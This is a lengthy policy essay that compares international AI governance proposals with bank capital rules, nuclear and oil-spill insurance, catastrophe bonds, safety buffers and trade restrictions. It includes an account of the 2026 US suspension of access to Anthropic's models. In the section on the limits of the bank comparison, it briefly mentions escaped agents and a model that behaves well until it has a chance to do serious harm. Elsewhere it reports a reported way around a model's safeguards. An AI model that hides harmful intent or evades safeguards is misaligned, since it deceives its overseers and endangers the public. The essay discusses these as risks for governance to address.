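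The list of 25 November 2026 has 29 banks, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese business news report. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in the 2.5% bucket. BNP Paribas moved up from 1.5% to 2%, while Japan's MUFG dropped from 1.5% to 1%. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a rise like BNP's would require another $2.5 billion of equity. The rules allow 12 months for this, after which the payout limits apply.

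The top bucket, which carries a 3.5% capital surcharge, is empty by design. If a bank ever reaches it, the Basel Committee will add another at 4.5%, so that banks always face a higher surcharge if they become more systemically important.

A bank's capital surcharge depends on how much damage its failure would do, not on how likely it is to fail. This approach is helpful for AI, because counting the hospitals and banks that rely on a model is much easier than estimating the chance that it will go badly wrong.

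### How rules without legal force reach banks

The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that it has no supranational authority and that its decisions "do not have legal force". The Committee decides by consensus, and its members commit to writing its standards into their own law by an agreed date. National regulators enforce these standards, as they do those of the Financial Stability Board.

Since 2012, the Basel Committee has run a programme to check on its members. The Committee's *RCAP* describes three kinds of review, which assess whether a member adopted the rules on time, whether its version matches the standard, and whether banks in different countries arrive at comparable ratios. The reviewers publish their grades, but the Committee's charter attaches no penalty to a bad one. In December 2014, they judged the European Union "materially non-compliant" on its risk-based capital rules,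 according to the Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union*.

Adoption of Basel III has been broad but late. The last major set of reforms was due on 1 January 2023. According to the Basel Committee, by the end of September 2025 the new credit risk rules were in effect in about 80% of member jurisdictions, but the market risk rules were in effect in nearly 40%. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reports that only about a third had fully implemented every revised standard, and that Turkey and India had none of them fully in effect. In March 2026, the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* reported that about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding standards or would shortly.

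Members can also weaken their own rules. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that American regulators have issued final and proposed rules since 2025 that would, on balance, lower the capital banks must hold, and that one proposal would change the surcharge for the most important banks. The Committee is due to publish reviews of the United States in 2027 and 2029. BIS's *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* finds that minimum requirements are consistent around the world but national add-ons vary.

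The Basel rules apply automatically to banks, but compliance is close to voluntary for states. A similar body for AI could expect most members to adopt its standard eventually, but not quickly, and it would have no remedy if the country with the most developers relaxed the rules.

### Three different guarantees for AI

A regulator could require three quite different things of an AI developer, and each fails in its own way.

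| What the developer must hold | When it loses the money or faces limits | What it mainly achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cover: money or insurance for harm to others | When someone suffers harm for which it is liable | Pays victims and makes risk expensive |
| A deposit | When a body finds a breach, even if nobody was hurt | Makes breaking the rules expensive |
| A safety reserve: staff, testing or computing power | When the reserve is too small for its models | Makes harm less likely |

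Bank capital combines features of liability cover and a safety reserve. It pays for losses, as liability cover does, but the payout limits apply before anyone outside the bank has lost money.

### Why a firm's own assets are not enough

Because companies have limited liability, a court can take what a company owns but not, normally, what its shareholders own. A company that might cause more harm than it could pay for is "judgment-proof" for the excess.

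A developer with $10 billion of assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm creates an expected harm of $500 million a year. The developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected payout is $100 million a year, and other people bear the remaining $400 million.

If a regulator requires $30 billion of cover in total, with $10 billion from the developer's own assets and $20 billion from insurance, the expected payout rises to $300 million. If the regulator instead requires $30 billion of insurance on top of the developer's assets, the expected payout is $400 million. An insurer that prices the risk accurately will pass its share on to the developer in the premium.

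Insurance changes which precautions are worth buying for a developer. Suppose a better security system would cost $120 million a year and halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $250 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile for society. Without insurance, the developer would save only $50 million and would not buy the system, but with insurance it would save $150 million and would buy it.

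Developers have even less financial incentive to take precautions that limit the size of a disaster. If a shutdown system could reduce the harm from $50 billion to $20 billion, the uninsured developer would save nothing, because it would lose its $10 billion either way. With $30 billion of cover, it would save $100 million a year. Reddy, who writes about nuclear insurance as a model for AI, says that once liability exceeds what a firm can pay, more investment in safety does not reduce its expected cost. That is true of the shutdown system, but too strong for precautions that make disasters less frequent.

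### Nuclear plants and oil tankers

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for an accident whether or not it was at fault, and require it to carry insurance or another financial guarantee. Victims in other countries normally claim in the courts of the country where the accident happened. In return, the treaties allow states to cap the operator's liability. The latest version of the Paris Convention, in force since 2022, requires any cap to be at least €700 million.

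Under the Price-Anderson Act, which the United States passed in 1957, nuclear reactor operators must buy the maximum available private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how its competitors run their plants.

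The required sums can still be far too small. Japan required about 120 billion yen of cover for the Fukushima plant. Since the 2011 accident, the plant's operator has paid over 10 trillion yen in compensation, more than 80 times as much, mostly with money advanced through a state-backed fund.

Oil-spill treaties are a better model for an international AI body, because tankers cross borders and their owners are often hard to sue. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* polluted British and French coasts in 1967, states agreed to require shipowners to insure against spills and to let victims claim directly from the insurer. Under the current treaty, which dates from 1992, members must check that any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil into or out of their ports is insured, even if it is registered in a country that never joined. A separate international fund pays when the owner's insurance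 runs out. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance the fund, so part of the cost falls on those who benefit from the trade.

Ports do most of the enforcing. Nearly all the world's major oil terminals require this kind of insurance for docking, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the American think tank CSIS. CSIS notes that Iran's exports plummeted when tankers carrying its oil could not get insurance and so could not unload. Enforcement is incomplete, however, and since 2022 a "shadow fleet" of old tankers, many with doubtful insurance, has carried Russian oil under sanctions.

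Compensation from insurance and the fund was also capped when the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002. The limit was about €172 million, while Spanish courts later assessed the damage at over €1.5 billion.

An AI treaty could copy the compulsory insurance certificate, the direct claim on the insurer and the shared fund from the oil-spill conventions. Causation would be harder to prove, however. Investigators can match an oil slick to a ship by its chemical composition, but a claim over a hacked bank would depend on the developer's logs.

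### Proposals to make AI developers carry cover

The most direct proposal is to have insurers assess AI developers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes it in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), in response to bills that would have developers choose and pay private organisations to certify them. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which competed for business from the issuers they rated. An insurer, by contrast, could lose money if it judged a developer too leniently. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Insurers would assess the models, write safety conditions into the policy and reassess the developer when it started a new frontier training run or released a model's weights.

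The insurance market is far from ready to cover large losses from AI. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some major insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, though specialist firms are entering the market. Weil points out that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and that Lloyd's underwriters cover losses from chatbot errors. Those policies cover much smaller harms than a bank collapse.

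Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Investors put money into a separate fund, and the AI developer pays them a high annual return. If a defined disaster happens, the fund goes to the victims. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a licence.

The essay estimates that five large developers paying about $10 million each a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is far too little for the imaginary developer above, which needs $20 billion, at least 40 times as much. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

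Such bonds are also expensive, because investors don't trust the estimate of expected loss and want to be paid several times that amount. With the essay's multiples, a bond with a 1% chance of total loss would pay 5% to 7% a year. On $20 billion of bonds, that is $1 billion to $1.4 billion, at least twice the expected harm of $500 million. If the 1% estimate is right, the requirement would stop some AI development that is worth its risk. If the true risk is 3%, the price is about fair. Nobody currently knows which estimate is right, and this is probably the best argument for starting with modest cover and raising it.

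Making developers liable for one another's unpaid damages would also enlarge the pool. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) and Lawfare both published a proposal for "shared residual liability", under which the other frontier firms would owe whatever the responsible firm could not pay after a catastrophe. Firms would then have a reason to monitor each other, as nuclear operators do in the United States. In the example, four other developers with $10 billion each would bring the available money to $50 billion, enough to cover the whole loss, but paying it would bankrupt the industry.

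Liability protects victims much less when developers don't have to hold insurance or another financial guarantee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers liable regardless of fault for harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, but it has no clause on insurance. The bill finds that no individual victim or deployer could absorb or insure against harm on that scale, yet a developer that ran out of assets could leave many victims unpaid. The bill would also make every developer who contributed to a model liable for the full amount, which helps victims only if more than one developer contributed.

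### Deposits that a developer can lose

An international body that holds a developer's deposit can keep it as a penalty for a breach that has not yet harmed anyone, such as releasing a model without the agreed safeguards, whereas insurance pays out after harm. Holding the deposit also saves the body from having to collect a fine from a developer in another country.

Construction companies commonly provide performance bonds, which pay the client if the builder doesn't finish the work. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) adapts the idea to AI agents, with payments held in escrow (by a third party until the job is done) and collateral for larger failures. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), an agent deposits computing time and forfeits it if it violates a contract, though the paper leaves the details to later work. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a bond for the company that runs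 an agent. The company loses part of the bond when investigators verify harm, but owes nothing beyond it if the agent stayed within its authorised limits. This cap would encourage companies to join, but it would also bring back limited liability, since a company with a $1 million bond would owe no more than that even if its agent caused $100 million of harm within those limits.

All three designs concern agents at work, not developers that break an international limit. For developers, as for concealed incidents, the deposit multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain from the breach. If releasing a model three months early were worth $2 billion and the chance of detection were 40%, the deposit would have to exceed $5 billion. The developer should also have to refill the deposit after a forfeit, because otherwise it would have no deposit to lose in the next breach, and insurers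 should not be allowed to cover the loss.

States could make deposits too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could back a promise not to misuse powerful AI by handing money, assets or computing resources to a third party, which would return them only if the country kept its word. The paper gives several reasons to doubt that this would work. If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed schedule, the government can wait until it has everything back and then break its promise. A permanent deposit would need some arrangement that still lets the country use the assets for legitimate purposes. A state with very powerful AI might also be able to steal the deposit back. The most serious problem is that any sum a legislature would approve may be trivial compared with the economic and military value of the technology.

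Companies could post a deposit of a few billion dollars. Forfeiting it would be a suitable penalty for process failures, which are the easiest breaches to prove. A deposit from a state would add little to a treaty that the state already wanted to keep.

### Safety reserves that grow with capability

The proposal closest to the Basel rules is in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. Mehta (2026) proposes that developers hold "buffers" of testing, independent audits and operational controls, rather than capital, for the models they use internally, often before any release. The buffer would be larger for models that could do more damage and for those that behave less reliably in tests.

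Mehta measures the possible damage as *C* × *A* × *R*. *C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach, or how many systems and users it can affect. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. A model trained with 10^26 operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, scores 4 × 10^25. A model cut off from other systems would otherwise score almost zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for any highly capable model.

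Measuring against the rest of the industry has a flaw. If a competitor releases a product with twice the reach of the previous leader, the first model's relative reach falls to 0.25 and its score halves, although it is as dangerous as before. A treaty should therefore use a fixed scale, so that a developer's required buffer does not shrink because another developer was reckless. Mehta, however, regards the moving scale as an advantage because it keeps up with the frontier.

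The measure of testing is better. It counts the hours that experts spend attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1, and ordinary customer access has a weight of 0.2. A thousand hours of testing by fully independent outsiders would therefore count as 200 with customer access and 1,000 with full access. This would give developers a reason to grant the access that outside evaluators now have to negotiate. Mehta calls the weights placeholders and would discount hours spent repeating old tests.

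Mehta also borrows the surcharge and the buffer that rises in a boom. The surcharge would apply to a "systemically important" tier of laboratories whose failure would do the most damage. Requirements would tighten when capabilities were advancing quickly. They would have to change faster than in banking, where a bank gets up to 12 months to meet a higher buffer. The length of tasks that models can complete would grow tenfold in those 12 months if it doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured. Mehta would adjust requirements over weeks to a few quarters, and immediately if a model crossed a declared danger threshold.

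This is currently a plan for a voluntary pilot that could later become law. It would be stronger with a payout table like the one for banks. For instance, a developer in the second band from the bottom might have to devote 80% of any new computing power to safety work until it was back above the line. A developer below the minimum would have to stop training more capable models.

Such a reserve would still differ from bank capital, which absorbs losses whatever their cause, because testing hours cannot absorb losses once a model has done harm. Safety work is also harder to identify than money. A developer could relabel ordinary product testing as safety testing, and research into making a model follow instructions can improve both safety and the product. Auditors would need a narrow definition of safety work, such as attempts to make the model break specified rules.

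### How far the comparison with banks holds

Critics of any such scheme first object that there is too little data. Banks can estimate how often borrowers default from records of millions of loans, but no one has a comparable record of AI disasters. Mehta replies that risk-weighted assets are also estimates and have still been useful. Weil notes that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses, and that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to provide cover.

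The reply works for moderate harms. But a satellite insurer can lose no more than the value of the satellites it covers, whereas one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of insured businesses in the same week. Reti and Weil add that a disaster large enough to trigger their bonds would probably also lower AI share prices, so investors would lose on both. An AI body could set the amount of cover the way bank surcharges are set, using indicators of potential damage such as how many essential services depend on a model. It would not need the missing probabilities to do this, although insurers would still need them to set a premium.

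Money also cannot undo a catastrophe. Weil accepts this, citing an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, more than any private fund could pay. The argument for insurance is that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, largely also make catastrophes less likely. This is convincing for stolen models and escaped agents, but less so for a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm, because an insurer that learns from small claims would have seen nothing unusual. Weil would also let courts award punitive damages after near misses, based on the disaster that almost happened, but courts would then have to estimate how likely that disaster was, which nobody knows.

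A rich developer might pay the premium and carry on. This is acceptable if money can repair the harm, because the premium is meant to reflect the harm and a developer that still finds the project worthwhile may be right. But no price is correct for an irreversible harm. The payout limits for banks are a useful guide because a bank can escape them only by adding capital, which fixes the shortfall that triggered them. A safety reserve works the same way but insurance does not, so a body that relies on insurance also needs the power to halt a dangerous model.

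High requirements may also protect the largest companies from competition. A $1 billion premium is affordable for a developer that raises tens of billions but would put a new one out of business. Mehta would keep the burden on small and open-source projects light, which is reasonable if their models are weak. But a small firm with a frontier model has the least to lose and so the weakest reason to be careful. Exempting firms by size would remove the requirement where the gap in liability is widest. The requirement should depend on the model's capability and reach, and a shared fund could help smaller firms meet it. Under shared liability, the large firms would also have a motive to keep newcomers out, so they should not decide who may join.

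An international body could set the minimum cover and the payout bands, and national regulators could apply them as they do international capital rules for banks. To avoid the delays of the Basel reforms, the body should also adopt the rule from the oil-spill treaties, so that each member refuses any frontier model without a valid certificate of cover, wherever the developer is based. A bank in Barbados could then claim from an insurer instead of suing a company abroad. This would work only if developers wanted access to members' markets enough to buy the cover.

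## Trade measures and market access

A market access measure makes selling, buying or operating across a border conditional on compliance with a set of rules, as when a port turns away an uninsured tanker. Such measures suit an international body with few powers of its own, because governments already control what crosses their borders. The regimes for ozone-destroying chemicals, endangered wildlife, carbon and aviation differ in who decides that a country or company should face a restriction, and in whether anyone must then impose it.

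### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments worried that production would move to countries that stayed outside the treaty, so Article 4 requires each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties and exports to them. The first import ban started in January 1990 and the first export ban in January 1993, according to the UN Environment Programme's copy of *Article 4*.

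The ban applies to a non-party without any finding against it, because anyone can look up which states have ratified the treaty. Members may still trade with a non-party as usual if a meeting of the parties decides that it fully complies with the Protocol's limits and has submitted data to show it. The ban therefore penalises a state more for its conduct than for its refusal to sign.

Article 4 also covers products that contain the chemicals. It required the parties to consider restricting products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, and in 1993 the parties decided that this was not feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but cannot tell by inspecting a circuit board which solvent the factory used to clean it.

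Under UNEP's *Article 4A*, a member that tries to stop producing a chemical on time but fails must ban its own exports of used and recycled stocks of that chemical. The Protocol's non-compliance procedure covers other aspects of the failure.

Every UN member state has now joined. South Korea had been expanding its CFC industry, and the prospect of losing export markets was probably a major reason why it joined in 1992. But the parties also set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so nobody can say how much of the Protocol's success is due to the trade ban. The ban worked mainly as a threat, and states had years to avoid it. The parties added HFCs, a group of chemicals, in 2016, but the ban on trading them with non-parties begins only in 2033.

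### Wildlife suspensions under CITES

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) uses trade suspensions against its own members. A typical case begins when a scientific committee or another country notices that a member exports more animals than its quota allows. The Secretariat tries to settle the matter. If it cannot, it informs the Standing Committee, a smaller group of member governments, which consults the country and may recommend that all parties suspend trade with it. This sequence applies to species that CITES has moved to a less strict level of protection, and its other procedures are similar.

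A CITES trade suspension can cover one species or every listed species. In 2016 the CITES Standing Committee recommended that parties stop commercial trade in all listed species with Guinea-Bissau and Liberia, which had not passed the laws that the treaty requires. The two countries had 60 days to pass the laws or agree on a timetable, but CITES recorded no change by the deadline.

Scanlon, a former head of the CITES Secretariat, notes that parties are expected to apply a suspension at their own borders but that the treaty does not oblige them to. In practice they take suspensions seriously. Voigt and Scanlon judge that the measures have greatly sped up compliance, although almost half the parties still lack fully adequate laws. They count 31 suspensions in place, all against developing countries.

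Some suspensions also last a long time. In January 2018, CITES listed 66 combinations of a species and a country under one of its review procedures, and all of them had been under suspension for more than two years. The exporters may not have changed their practices, or nobody may have checked whether they had.

The Committee can also decline to act on strong evidence. Before the Committee's February 2025 meeting, the Secretariat urged it to suspend Cambodia's trade in long-tailed macaques, which laboratories buy for research. According to Mongabay's *CITES secretariat urges suspension of Cambodian long-tailed macaque trade* (2025), five of the country's six registered breeding farms had reported more births than seemed biologically possible. The Committee did not adopt the proposal. *CITES sides with industry*, by the campaign group Rise for Animals, blames the countries that buy the monkeys.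 An AI body that let governments vote on each restriction would have the same problem, since many would be voting on a model that their own hospitals and ministries use.

### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism does not require a breach at all. EU factories pay for their carbon emissions, and the charge makes importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity pay a similar price for emissions abroad:

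charge = emissions × (EU carbon price − carbon price already paid abroad)

An importer owes €100 on a tonne of steel if making it emitted two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU carbon price is €80 per tonne emitted, and the producer has already paid €30 per tonne emitted at home. Importers will pay the full amount only from 2034, when the EU stops giving its own factories free allowances in these sectors.

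Under the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, the importer reports the emissions from producing its goods, and an independent verifier checks any figures that come from the factory. If the importer has no verified figures, the EU applies default values, which it sets high enough that a reasonably clean producer gains by supplying verified ones. An AI regime could similarly treat a model that no outsider has tested as if it had done badly in the tests, which would give the developer a reason to allow outside testing.

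The effect of the EU's carbon border charge on emissions is still unknown. The charge applies to goods imported since January 2026, and importers buy their first certificates in February 2027. Turkey and other exporting countries have moved towards carbon prices of their own, which let them keep revenue that would otherwise go to the EU, though several were considering this anyway.

### Aviation audits and flight restrictions

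The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how well each government supervises its airlines. It can announce a "significant safety concern" about a country, but it cannot ground a plane. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, states are required to recognise one another's airline and pilot certificates only if the issuing state meets ICAO's minimum standards. A bad audit therefore gives other governments a legal basis for refusing to recognise a country's certificates.

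The United States and the EU act on their own assessments, which draw on ICAO's work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts countries into one of two categories. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones. The EU bans unsafe airlines and can ban every airline that a particular government supervises.

Thailand's case shows that an ICAO finding does not determine whether or when other regulators impose or lift restrictions. ICAO announced a significant safety concern in June 2015. In December, the FAA moved the country to Category 2, while the EU reviewed Thai airlines and did not add them to its list. Thailand reorganised its regulator, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025.

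Restricting all of a country's airlines puts pressure on its government, but it also harms the competent airlines. The EU makes exceptions to reduce this harm. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and let Garuda, the national carrier, return in 2009, while most of the others stayed banned for longer, some until 2018. An AI regime should also make exceptions, so that a careful developer can keep its customers while its government fixes its rules.

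| Regime | Who finds the breach | Who restricts trade | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Nobody needs to; the parties may exempt a non-party that complies | Every party, under a treaty duty | Every state joined, for several reasons |
| CITES | The Standing Committee, on the Secretariat's evidence | Each party, without a treaty duty | Faster compliance, but only developing countries are under suspension |
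| EU carbon charge | No breach needed; importers report emissions | The EU, through a charge | Too early to tell |
| Aviation | ICAO audits; the US and EU also make their own assessments | The US and EU, by choice | Governments reform their regulators, sometimes over many years |

### Barrett's critical number

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains why a trade ban can matter even if members hardly ever use it. Every state benefits when others reduce a shared danger, whether or not it helps, so each would rather free-ride on the others' efforts. If members restrict trade with non-parties, staying out becomes more expensive with each state that joins.

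Suppose there are 20 equal states, and each member has a net loss of 2 from complying, after counting what it gains from its own restraint. Without trade measures, no state joins. Now suppose members restrict trade with non-parties, and each non-party loses 5 multiplied by the members' share of the 20 states. With four members, a non-party loses 1, so it still does better outside. With eight it loses 2, the same as from complying, and with 12 it loses 3. A state therefore does better by joining once there are more than eight members, and each new member increases the loss from staying out.

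This leaves two stable outcomes, one where nobody joins and one where everybody does. The problem becomes getting enough states to join together, rather than stopping them from free-riding. A treaty can do this with a clause that delays its start until enough states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. In the example, a treaty that started with exactly eight members would be fragile, and one that started with ten would be safer, because with eight, a member thinking of leaving would face only seven others and lose 1.75.

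The critical number also depends on how much the ban hurts members. If every closed trade link hurts both sides equally, a state that joins is hurt by losing its trade with the states still outside, so joining benefits it only once 14 of the other 19 have joined. Members must also be willing to carry out the threat. CFC users could buy alternatives, and a ban on imports protected members' own chemical companies from outside competitors. A country that relies on one foreign AI model may have neither advantage.

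Negotiators have considered the same approach for plastics. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* recommends that they consider banning imports of plastic materials and products from non-parties to discourage free-riding.

The assumption that states are equal is the weak point for AI. A country without a frontier developer might give up only 0.2 on the same scale by joining, so the threat of losing trade with even one member would be enough to bring it in. But if a country with a leading developer had to slow its main growth industry and lost 6 by doing so, it would never join, because the most it could lose in trade by staying out is just under 5. A treaty could therefore gain 18 of the 20 states and still miss the two with leading developers, which are the source of the danger.

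### Chips, cloud services, models and goods

AI chips are the closest match to a controlled chemical because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Members could agree to sell chips and chip-making equipment only to one another. However, only three of the eight proposed AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include export controls on AI chips.

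One of the three is the plan for a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). It combines export controls with limits on chip production, licences and a register of chips, so that nobody could assemble enough computing power for a forbidden training run. The trade restriction would prevent a breach instead of punishing it. Prevention is attractive because a model is hard to take back once it exists, but the plan requires nearly every chip-making country to take part from the beginning.

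Developers can get around a chip ban by renting access to chips abroad through cloud services. Only one of the eight proposals would restrict non-parties' access to members' cloud services. Cloud providers can enforce such a restriction if they know who their customers are and who owns those customers.

Countries can restrict either imports or exports of models. Importing countries could refuse a foreign model whose developer is in breach, as Macron and Mottley suggested at Bridgetown. A determined individual could still reach the model through a connection in another country, but the restriction could stop banks, hospitals and government departments, which sign contracts and answer to regulators. Failures spread because these customers depend on the model. The developer's home state can also stop exports, which is far more thorough because it cuts off all foreign users at once.

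The last group is goods and services that involve AI, and the Montreal Protocol's distinction is useful here. Some products contain a model or call one over the internet, such as a medical device that sends its readings to a frontier model. An importer can declare this, and an inspector can check it. Other products were only made with AI's help, such as a drug that a model designed or software that it wrote. As with the circuit boards, an inspector usually can't tell, so a treaty should exempt these products.

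### Certifying jurisdictions

The most detailed proposal of this kind, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023), uses aviation as a model. It suggests an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for how governments regulate civilian AI, audit each government against them, and certify states instead of companies. Member states would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

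This division of work has advantages. The organisation would need no power over companies and would not have to examine every model. National regulators would keep their authority, and the penalty would come from importing states, which have the means to impose it. On the four questions for judging a body, the scheme produces a finding about a named addressee and gives others a duty to act on it, whereas ICAO's audits produce only the finding.

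Customs services could not enforce the import ban if it covered everything that AI helped to make, because it would apply to a large part of world trade and depend on facts that nobody can check. A ban limited to models, cloud services and products that contain or call a model would be workable. A country's certificate is also weak evidence about any particular developer, since a government with excellent laws could fail to notice one reckless laboratory. Importing states would therefore need to be able to refuse that laboratory's models even if its country held a certificate.

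A harder problem is that the organisation might have to refuse a certificate to the United States or China. Its auditors would be under heavy pressure to pass either country if they knew that a refusal would close the world's markets to the leading models. ICAO's auditors are under less pressure because their results do not ground planes automatically. A graded certificate would help, because a first failure could bar new models while leaving existing ones on sale, much as a Category 2 rating stops an airline from adding routes.

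Later work has developed the inspection half of the idea more than the trade half. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, a long 2025 study of verification by Ben Harack, Trager and others includes inspections of chip factories and a register of where chips are, but no export controls. In his 2024 essay *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe proposes a club of states that regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI with other countries and use export controls to keep non-members from undercutting them. The club would start with the United States and its allies, so it depends less on universal agreement, but China would probably see it as an alliance against China.

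### The American restriction of June 2026

The largest restriction on access to a frontier model so far resulted from one government's order. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order did not cover Americans or Anthropic's other models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5.

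The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the method exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. According to S&P Global, the head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Neither side published enough for an outsider to decide who was right.

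Legally, the order was a notice to one company that it now needed a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal power poorly suited to this use. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. It also treated use of the model as an export, although users receive only the model's answers, not the model itself. The government could argue that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers. But under the same regulations, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an expert might be able to reconstruct the source code from it.

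Commerce began easing the controls on 26 June, when it let named organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The following week Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, withdrew the remaining controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them.

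Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The case showed that a home state can cut off worldwide access to a hosted model within hours, which no international body could do today. It also showed that this power is blunt, since customers in allied countries lost access along with everyone else and their governments had no say.

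A treaty could set clearer rules for using the same power. Members would give their regulators explicit authority to suspend foreign access to a model, so that they didn't have to stretch export law to do it. Regulators would use this authority when the body's panel made a finding, or for a fixed number of days while the panel reviewed an urgent case. The developer would receive written reasons. None of this would help if the home state refused to act, because access is controlled from its territory.

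### Smuggling, remote access and open weights

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but some buyers have got around the controls. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports that Chinese universities on an American blacklist obtained Nvidia's chips. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, over possible export violations. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Companies inside the United States can also pass chips abroad. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that some American companies with Chinese owners leased or sold advanced chips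 to firms in Southeast Asia.

Renting computing power from data centres in third countries used to be an even easier way for Chinese companies to get around the restrictions. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced a rule to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who sells or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on, but American-owned buyers are exempt.

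The licence applies to the chips instead of the rental, which avoids the legal question raised by the June letter. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips. A customer just below it, running the chips at 40% of their top speed, could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over a year. The rule adds together data centres that work as a unit, but a customer could still split its work between unrelated providers, which do not normally tell each other who their customers are. A treaty body could collect the providers' customer records from all members and add them up, which no single government can do.

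Trade measures cannot stop the spread of open weights because, as Reddie notes, nobody can practically contain them after publication. The November rule formally abolished an unenforced American control on the export of certain model weights. Members could still forbid their banks and ministries to use a listed open model, and could deny chips to its developer. To keep the model from everyone else, they would have to prevent its release, so the duty to test must apply before publication.

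### World trade law

Most countries are members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid bans on imports and exports and require equal treatment of other members. A state that closes its market to a non-party's AI products therefore needs an exception. For goods, Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows measures that are necessary to protect human life or health, among other aims. Cloud services and model access are probably services, which a separate agreement covers. That agreement has a similar exception and another for public order. It requires a country to open its market only in the sectors where it has promised to do so.

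A ban on a model that helps people make biological weapons would fit the health exception well, but a ban on a model that hacks into banks would have to rely on the public order exception, which covers only genuine and serious threats to a fundamental interest of society. In either case, the importing state must also show that a less restrictive measure, such as allowing the model with extra safeguards, would not be enough.

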